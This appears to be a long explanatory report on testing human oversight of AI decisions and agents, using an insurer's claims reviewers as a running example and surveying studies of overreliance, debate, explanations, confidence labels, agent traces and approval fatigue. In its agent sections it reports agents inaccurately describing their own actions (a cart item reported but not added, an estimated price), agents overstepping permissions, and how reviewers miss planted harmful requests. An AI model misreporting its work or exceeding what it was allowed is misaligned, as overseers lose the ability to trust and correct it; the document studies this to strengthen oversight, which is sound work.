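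In one item, raters had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. All three people working alone chose correctly, in 27 to 80 seconds. Gemini then broke the task into questions such as which reply was more empathetic, and its answers all favoured the other reply. All three assisted raters followed it, after 57 to 347 seconds. They spent longer and went through more steps, but the steps only restated the model's preference. (The dataset left out the earlier conversation, so the "correct" answer is itself open to some doubt.)

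Assistance could mislead people even when the model was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its answers to smaller questions. Each of the three raters started from a different one of these answers and chose a different wrong director.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show what the assistance caused. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without assistance, compared with 43 who had subtasks.

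A difference in skill probably doesn't explain the main pattern, though. Less skilled raters would have done worse on everything, but the assisted raters did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right. That could happen if the assisted raters were already more inclined to defer to AI, and only random assignment would rule this out.

Most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on the study's cultural questions came from a software fault, which the researchers found and fixed. The software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people typed their answers in an unexpected format. It had discarded only 0.08% of the ratings with subtasks, because that screen restricted what people could type.

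Instead of having a model assist people, a program could collect answers from each separately and choose between them. With Sonnet and the unassisted raters, a program that picked the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But nobody yet has a reliable way to choose. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and answer source, and even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

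### Critics and debates

An AI critic points out possible faults in an output and leaves the verdict to the overseer. This should help people catch errors they would recognise once pointed out. In McAleese and colleagues' study of code written by ChatGPT, individuals did better with a critic than without one, but Shi and colleagues note that people with the critic did no better than the critic alone. An insurer with a critic that good would have to show that its reviewers still improve on the critic's results.

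A critic can also be wrong, and a reviewer who can't judge a claim can't judge criticism of it either. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the correct answer should have an advantage.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates failed to help judges with difficult reading questions in 2022. A year later, debate did better than a single adviser, but the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, whereas in claims handling the reviewer can usually open the same file as the AI.

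More recent experiments with human judges are more favourable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, and the gain was about the same in both groups. With a single AI adviser, accuracy among people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

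Carro and colleagues asked participants to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, which questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

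More than half of the gain from 41.3% to 57.6% could have come from people who lost confidence in their first answer and guessed again, since guesses would be right 50% of the time. The percentages also correspond to only about 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Guessing is less likely to explain Rahman and colleagues' result, because their judges started well above 50% and guessing would have lowered their scores.

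The comparison with a single adviser is also easy to misread, because Carro and colleagues assigned the adviser each of the two statements in turn, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. The insurer's AI is right far more often, so a reviewer who follows it does much better than someone who follows that adviser. To find out whether debate helps with claims, the tester would have to compare it with the AI's ordinary decision and the reason it gives, at its ordinary error rate.

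Independent voting by several judges did better still. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers into group votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked after reading a debate. If an insurer can afford several reviewers for a difficult claim, it should probably collect their answers separately before they meet.

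Debate also takes time, since each judge had up to 600 words to read. The insurer couldn't use a language model to predict whether its reviewers would benefit. Accuracy after a debate rose from 84.8% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was, although the drop could be due to chance.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

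A written rationale is supposed to help reviewers check a decision, but reviewers may also accept the decision because of it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in a real competition for ideas on global health, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 people decide which of 48 entries should go forward. People worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

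Across 3,002 screening decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. They screened better than people without help, whether the AI gave only a recommendation or also a rationale. Adding the rationale made people follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions. There were also signs that it made them reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

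*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, separates factual criteria from subjective ones. When the AI failed an entry on a factual criterion, giving a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. This is probably because people could check the facts in the entry but had no similar way to check an opinion.

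The 12 extra points of agreement with the AI are not a fall in the catch rate, and they may not be overreliance, because these were matters of opinion with no answer key to show that the AI was wrong. But if the rationale had helped people judge the entries, the extra agreement should have come with better decisions, and it didn't.

A study of skin lesions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 used cases whose correct diagnoses were known. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI diagnoses lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when given without a reason and by 21.1% when a language model explained them. Explanations of correct diagnoses raised lay people's accuracy more than the diagnosis alone did, so explanations made them rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Primary care physicians were misled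 less by explanations of wrong diagnoses, but explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than the diagnosis alone did.

Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI guessed from biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. People overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. In signal detection terms, highlighting gendered words seems to have changed people's criterion (how readily they overrode the AI) without improving their sensitivity (how well they could tell when it was wrong).

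An explanation is more likely to reduce overreliance when it makes a wrong decision easy to check. For the burst-pipe claim, a reviewer can easily check a reason that includes the report date and the 30-day limit, but has to look both up if the reason is just "reported too late." The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues fits this idea, since people caught more errors when they could compare a meal with four similar plates than when they saw a list of ingredients.

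Adding text to an interface does not necessarily make a model's predictions easier to check. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's prediction and asked them to predict someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. GPT-4 wrote a comment on how each fact about the person might support the model's prediction. Showing the seven or eight comments did not significantly improve decisions, whether they appeared all at once or one by one.

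Li and colleagues then used data from earlier participants to estimate how each comment would affect a decision. An algorithm used these estimates to choose which comments to show, to make a correct decision more likely. People who saw its selection were significantly more accurate and relied less on wrong predictions than those who saw comments chosen in other ways. The algorithm showed fewer but more informative comments.

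Less reading may be part of the reason, but the algorithm also steered people towards the answer it rated as likely to be right. This can help only if the algorithm reliably detects when the model is wrong, and an insurer with such an algorithm might do better to use it to correct the AI. GPT-4 was also told to write comments that supported the model's prediction, with the stated aim of enhancing trust in AI advice. Comments that argued both sides might have helped without any selection.

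A simpler option is to show the AI's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of AI help for people checking factual sentences. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence, and seeing its conclusion led to overreliance.

The insurer could apply this by showing the report date beside the time limit before revealing the word "refuse". But the AI would still select which evidence to show. If it leaves out the plumber's report of slow wear, a reviewer who trusts its selection will miss it. A test of this design therefore needs many cases that deliberately omit relevant evidence.

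### Confidence labels and warnings

Confidence labels are meant to help reviewers see which decisions deserve a closer look. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested these labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. People answered a puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

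The label was correct on eight puzzles, showing high confidence when the AI was right or low confidence when it was wrong. It showed the opposite on seven and "medium" on the other five. The two ratios in the table are of mistakes to good decisions, so lower is better.

| | Label fitted | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, compared with keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
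| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, compared with switching | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Average usefulness rating | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Showing low confidence on correct advice did the most harm, because people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it. Their ratings of the advice's usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, barely reflected this problem. They rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48) than with low confidence (1.87), so a supplier could make its tool more popular by making it sound more confident.

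Calibration is a property of many confidence scores taken together. About 90% of the decisions that a calibrated AI marks as 90% certain are right. Fregosi and colleagues instead sorted single puzzles by whether the label happened to be helpful or misleading, and called the two sets calibrated and miscalibrated. Everyone saw both sets mixed together, and anyone who follows labels will gain from the helpful ones and lose from the misleading ones. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but not that a calibrated display would add 20 points.

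A perfectly calibrated score can be useless. If the insurer's AI is right on 80% of claims and shows "80%" beside every one, the score is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which claims to check. Reviewers need wrong decisions to have lower scores than right ones. In the data from Shi and colleagues, a right answer would have a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Chance would give 50%. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

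A warning can also come from other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

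The physicians with these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results for any interface feature, because the trial was randomised, the participants were professionals and the scorers did not know who had seen the nudges.

The published summary gives one score for all six cases, so the gain could have come from rejecting more bad advice, accepting more good advice, or both. It also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

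A bigger concern is that the errors were planted. People wrote them into ChatGPT's advice, so other models may have detected them easily. Language models often share the errors they make on their own, which would make those harder for another model to catch. In Shi and colleagues' data, failures were more correlated between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60) than between models and people (0.41). The light might therefore stay green for many of an AI's own errors, and the puzzle experiment suggests that false reassurance leads people to give up correct answers. An insurer that wants to use such a light should first run it on the AI's past mistakes and count how many it flags.

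### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing, such as asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer, gives them a reason to look again if the AI disagrees. In 2021, *To Trust or to Think* reported that such designs can reduce overreliance, and many later papers recommend them on that basis. The results of a brain-teaser experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues also favoured answering first, but the AI in that experiment was never wrong.

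A trial with a failing AI was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

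Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%, and those who answered first scored 52%.

Answering first did not help and may have hurt. Each group had 24 people, and individuals differed greatly, so the 95% interval for the last block is wide, from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. The trial doesn't show that cognitive forcing is harmful, but it makes a large benefit in this setting unlikely.

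The participants who answered first gave about equally accurate first answers throughout, but they became less confident in them and then deferred to an AI that was usually wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The physicians in the nudge trial also saw a general accuracy figure, so an insurer that displays one should check what happens when the AI gets worse.

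Although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row, only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline unprompted afterwards, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

The trial's always-wrong AI is an extreme case, and every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. This may have confused people as well as warned them. But first answers stayed stable in one group, which is evidence against tiredness or confusion as the main explanation, at least for that group.

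The insurer could still use reviewers' first answers without asking them to revise those answers. When a reviewer's decision differs from the AI's, the system could pass the claim to a senior colleague, who sees both. That would preserve the kind of correction that participants in the heart-sound trial made and then abandoned. But it would cost more, since every disagreement takes a second person's time, and it would miss the errors on which the reviewer and the AI agree.

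### Telling reviewers how decisions turned out

Participants in the heart-sound trial had to work out for themselves that the AI was failing. Telling people the correct answer after each case, known as outcome feedback, should help them learn when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The evidence comes mainly from the reanalysis of the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. Another version of that reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), compares studies with and without feedback, whether or not they included explanations. People and AI together did slightly better than whichever performed better alone in studies with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in studies without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

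The difference was larger among studies in which the AI explained its answers. In those studies, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60, although the interval ran from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if explanations give people something to learn about. A reviewer who learns how claims turned out might discover that the reason "reported too late" is often wrong for large claims. She has less to learn from if she sees only "refuse".

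The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies one at a time. This is only partly reassuring, because just 24 results came from studies with both feedback and explanations, and the analysis measured overall performance, not the catch rate. The analysis may also understate the benefit, because most studies averaged early and late trials together. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials with no practice, so people had little time to learn.

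The insurer would also have to decide where its feedback comes from. Successful appeals reveal wrongful refusals, but customers rarely complain about wrongful payments, so reviewers would learn about only one kind of error from appeals. Feedback after every real claim could make reviewers more reluctant to reject claims, as in the experiments on rare targets. Practice sessions with known answers and a higher share of errors would avoid both problems, though none of these studies tested this.

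### The features compared

Few of the experiments measured catch rates and false-alarm rates directly. For the others, the table shows people's accuracy on cases the AI got wrong and on cases it got right.

| Feature | Catch rate | False alarms | Time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers with reasons | Worse: 16 points lower on the AI's errors | Better: 7 points higher on its right answers | Longer times did not reliably bring gains | Large sample, no known random assignment |
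| Subtasks filled in by the AI | Worse: 14 points lower | Better: 12 points higher | Longer times did not reliably bring gains | Large sample, no known random assignment |
| AI critic | Helped individuals, but not beyond the critic alone | Unclear | Unclear | Limited |
| Debate | Not separated; overall accuracy up 7 to 16 points | Not separated | Up to 600 words to read in one study | Two favourable experiments with human judges, in an artificial setting |
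| Written reasons | Worse for lay people; physicians resisted better | Better for lay people | Not reported | Several experiments, but effects differ by task and expertise |
| Selected comments | Better | Unclear | Fewer comments to read | One randomised experiment |
| Evidence without a verdict | Probably better | Unclear | Unclear | One study of fact-checking |
| Confidence labels | Better when errors have low scores, worse when they have high ones | Better when right answers have high scores, worse when they have low ones | Not reported | Good evidence that people follow labels, little on real scores |
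| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Not separated; overall score up 7.6 points | Not separated | Not reported | One randomised trial with planted errors |
| Answering before seeing the AI | Early gains, but no benefit with a failing AI | Not separated | Adds a step | Mixed |
| Outcome feedback | Not separated; better overall results alongside explanations | Not separated | Not reported | Weak, from comparisons between studies |

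## Testing oversight of agents that take many steps

The claims reviewer has so far judged one decision at a time. Suppose the insurer now gives the work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. To settle the burst-pipe claim, the agent reads the policy, emails the customer, orders a plumber's report, works out the cost and issues the payment. It takes 40 steps and leaves a trace, a record of those steps that the reviewer can read. At step 12 the plumber's report won't open, so the agent uses £5,200, the average cost of a burst pipe, instead of the £8,000 in the report. The later steps contain no new mistakes, but they build on the wrong figure, and the customer gets £2,800 too little.

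### How the test has to change

To plant this error, the tester has to change step 12 and let the agent carry on from there, in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. If the tester changes only that step, later steps will still mention £8,000, and reviewers will catch the contradiction rather than the mistake. Some errors should come early and some late, since an early one leaves more sensible-looking steps between the mistake and the result.

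The reviewer needs to find the source of an error as well as notice it. If she rejects £5,200 because it looks low but can't say where the figure came from, the agent may make the same substitution on its next attempt. The tester should record separately whether she rejects the result, whether she points to step 12, and whether the customer ends up with the right amount.

It also matters when the reviewer steps in. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found at least four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. A test can cover planning by including a faulty plan, and review by including a completed payment that is wrong. If the insurer expects reviewers to do other work while the agent runs, the test has to give them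 other work too. Catching an error helps less after the money has gone, so the tester should record which irreversible steps the agent had already taken.

Review time is also harder to measure. A reviewer who watches the agent for 20 minutes and then decides in 30 seconds has spent 20.5 minutes on the claim. The tester should count time spent watching, reading, answering the agent's questions and redoing its work, as well as how many runs need a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

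### Three studies of one agent's traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

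In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family with two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

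People and the agent did better on the other tasks. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online cart and in five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two. A test should therefore include some errors that reviewers can find only by comparing the trace with what happened.

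The aquarium task also had no single correct answer. Prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site makes visitors tick a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have done whatever was easier on each site.

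Some people changed their idea of a correct result as they went along. One noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". Others added dishes after seeing the menu. The researchers adjusted the answer key to each person's changes and accepted the agent's default choices unless the person had asked for something else. The insurer could ask reviewers to list the requirements for a correct result before the run and let them revise the list afterwards. If the agent makes an assumption that breaks a written rule and the reviewer misses it, that counts as a missed error. If the policy has no rule about a choice, such as whether to replace a carpet with the same brand, the tester can record only whether the reviewer noticed the choice.

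The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. Another summary gave a written answer with citations linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
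|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the process but hides the details of each step, so it may have encouraged this mistake. But each summary had its own three tasks, and the errors in the flowchart's tasks may have been harder to catch. Even if the tasks were equally hard, the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the list would have a margin of error of about 28 points. The study is a good source of ideas for a new interface, but it doesn't show which of the three summaries works best.

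In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with an interface that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new people judged four finished runs with each interface, of which two were right and two were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks. The effect sizes are Hedges' g.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
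|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time on errors that people found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in errors that people missed, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People gave two more correct verdicts out of 48 with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, and both were on right answers. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

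The 41 seconds saved are uncertain too, because the interval includes zero. The comparison covers only the errors that people found, and these may have differed between the two interfaces. Timing stopped when people gave their verdict, but in the second study it also included thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so the two studies' times aren't comparable.

An insurer should worry most about the rise in confidence, although the interval for that rise only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements were one cause. They made the lists by hand and relied on the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Automating the lists could introduce further mistakes.

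Samples of twelve can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is among claims reviewers, and "no meaningful effect on accuracy" here is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Participants could also use the web freely and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

### Finding the stage at which a check fails

A larger experiment shows what people do between opening an agent's work and accepting it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the silent defects passed the checks that the 36 programmers had to run. The researchers followed 71 attempts at these tasks:

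| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways, for a total of 28. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

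Most people checked something, so counting clicks or opened documents would have made their oversight look better than it was. The insurer should record whether a reviewer opened the plumber's report, which contains the evidence against the £5,200 payment. A reviewer who opened it and still accepted the payment needs different help from one who only checked the arithmetic.

Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Even so, testers should avoid putting an obvious error just before a subtle one.

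### Longer traces and AI overseers

A detailed trace might make an overseer complacent, because it presents everything as already checked by the agent, or more suspicious, because it contains more claims to doubt. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, using five language models as overseers and no people.

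Each model judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as price and service. Half of the recommendations failed exactly one criterion, and a customer review on the screen always showed the failure. The recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed account of each check, or a detailed account plus a statement that a particular criterion had been re-examined. For wrong recommendations, this statement was false and named the failed criterion. The models made 4,551 usable judgements.

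The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of trace detail. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they were about, false alarms rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. Sensitivity (d') hardly changed, while the criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so the models needed less evidence to reject. Moving to a detailed trace would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

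Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut false alarms considerably, though in three models they still rose as the trace became more detailed. One of these, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96% when the names were missing. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. So the result does not apply equally to all AI overseers, and we can learn little from it about well-hidden errors, since the evidence was always in view.

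People in the Microsoft studies made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. An insurer therefore shouldn't use AI overseers to decide how much detail its human reviewers need. If an AI checks traces before people see them, the insurer should test that AI on many correct runs, because it may otherwise add to the reviewers' work by sending them runs that have no errors.

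### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Many agents pause during a task to show a person an approval prompt before a consequential action, such as issuing a payment. The approval rate, the share of requests that people allow, is the easiest thing to measure. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It sees these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

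A high approval rate, like a high rate of agreement with an AI's decisions, is weak evidence that people approve requests without checking them, since most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, but they may have rejected some because they disliked them, not because the plans were dangerous. Some published rates measure automated approvals instead of human ones. OpenAI's 99.1% figure for its Codex agent is the share of requests that an automated reviewer approved.

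Testing whether people are paying attention requires planting harmful requests. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught just six that the classifier missed.

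About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% caught it after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

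Testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Even so, a catch rate below 14% on commands chosen to be obvious is too low to rely on. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11%. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%.

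Better prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In the main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, but the file's contents are not.

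Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four prompts:

| Prompt | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

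People with the fuller prompts rejected more requests, both harmful and harmless, but they were also better at telling the two apart. The pooled rates imply that d', which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the shortest prompt to about 1.8 with the consequence statement. Most of the gain came from showing the facts. Stating the consequence added 7.9 points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people missed 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they had the log or the statement.

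The consequence statements were always correct, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing what happens when they are wrong. The insurer should run that test before showing reviewers a line such as "this payment covers the full cost in the plumber's report". Harmful requests will also be much rarer at work than in this experiment, and if each prompt takes twice as long to read, reviewers may have stopped reading them by the fiftieth.

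Some people never see the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it named a script without showing what it would do. A test that makes everyone answer prompts will overestimate how much protection prompts give. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares prompts with standing rules and automated review, using fairer measures. It measures how much overreach each one blocks, how many necessary actions it lets through, how many prompts it produces, and how long people spend on them.

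To measure fatigue, the insurer could give each reviewer 200 prompts in an afternoon and plant one harmful request at a random point in each quarter of the session. Because every reviewer would see harmful requests both early and late, differences between reviewers couldn't explain a decline in the catch rate. Also tracking rejections of harmless requests would show whether reviewers had become less willing to reject requests or worse at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The tester shouldn't treat the approval rate as a measure of trust because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

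### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage outlasts a single session. Agents produce more material than people can review, so people skim and approve. As people do less of the work, they lose track of the current task and lose the expertise they need to step in. This extends the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

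Overseeing agents that take many steps may also create a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent, it will learn from tired reviewers' approvals to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. In the third Microsoft study, people caught no more errors but became more confident when they missed one, which shows how the first part of the loop could happen. But that agent did not learn from their verdicts, and the full loop remains a hypothesis.

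The evidence that attention fades is stronger than the evidence that people lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss under automation, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is very different from reviewing an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* gives more direct evidence that skill matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. If people lose that skill, their oversight will probably get worse.

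The same experiment offers little sign that using agents causes the loss. People with more experience of agents were no better or worse at fixing defects, although skilled programmers may use agents most, which could hide some harm. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Some of that improvement may have come from wariness of the test, since one participant said the results had suggested "a trap in the questions".

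In daily use, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which would be a sensible use of their attention. But they may also give the agent harder tasks, and an interruption doesn't show that anyone caught an error.

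Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt.

The insurer could test whether overseeing the agent erodes reviewers' skill, and whether regular practice protects it, by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups for six months. One group would oversee the agent all week, and the other would spend one day a week settling claims without it. At the start and the end, both groups would decide a set of claims alone and review a set of traces with planted errors. If the first group got worse at both tasks and the second didn't, the insurer would have good evidence for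 both effects.

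## Deciding that an interface works and checking it in daily use

Suppose the new claims screen does better than the old one in a test. The insurer still has to decide whether it is good enough to use, and later check whether reviewers are still catching errors after months of routine work. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
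|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | Whether people will put up with the screen | Whether they catch errors |
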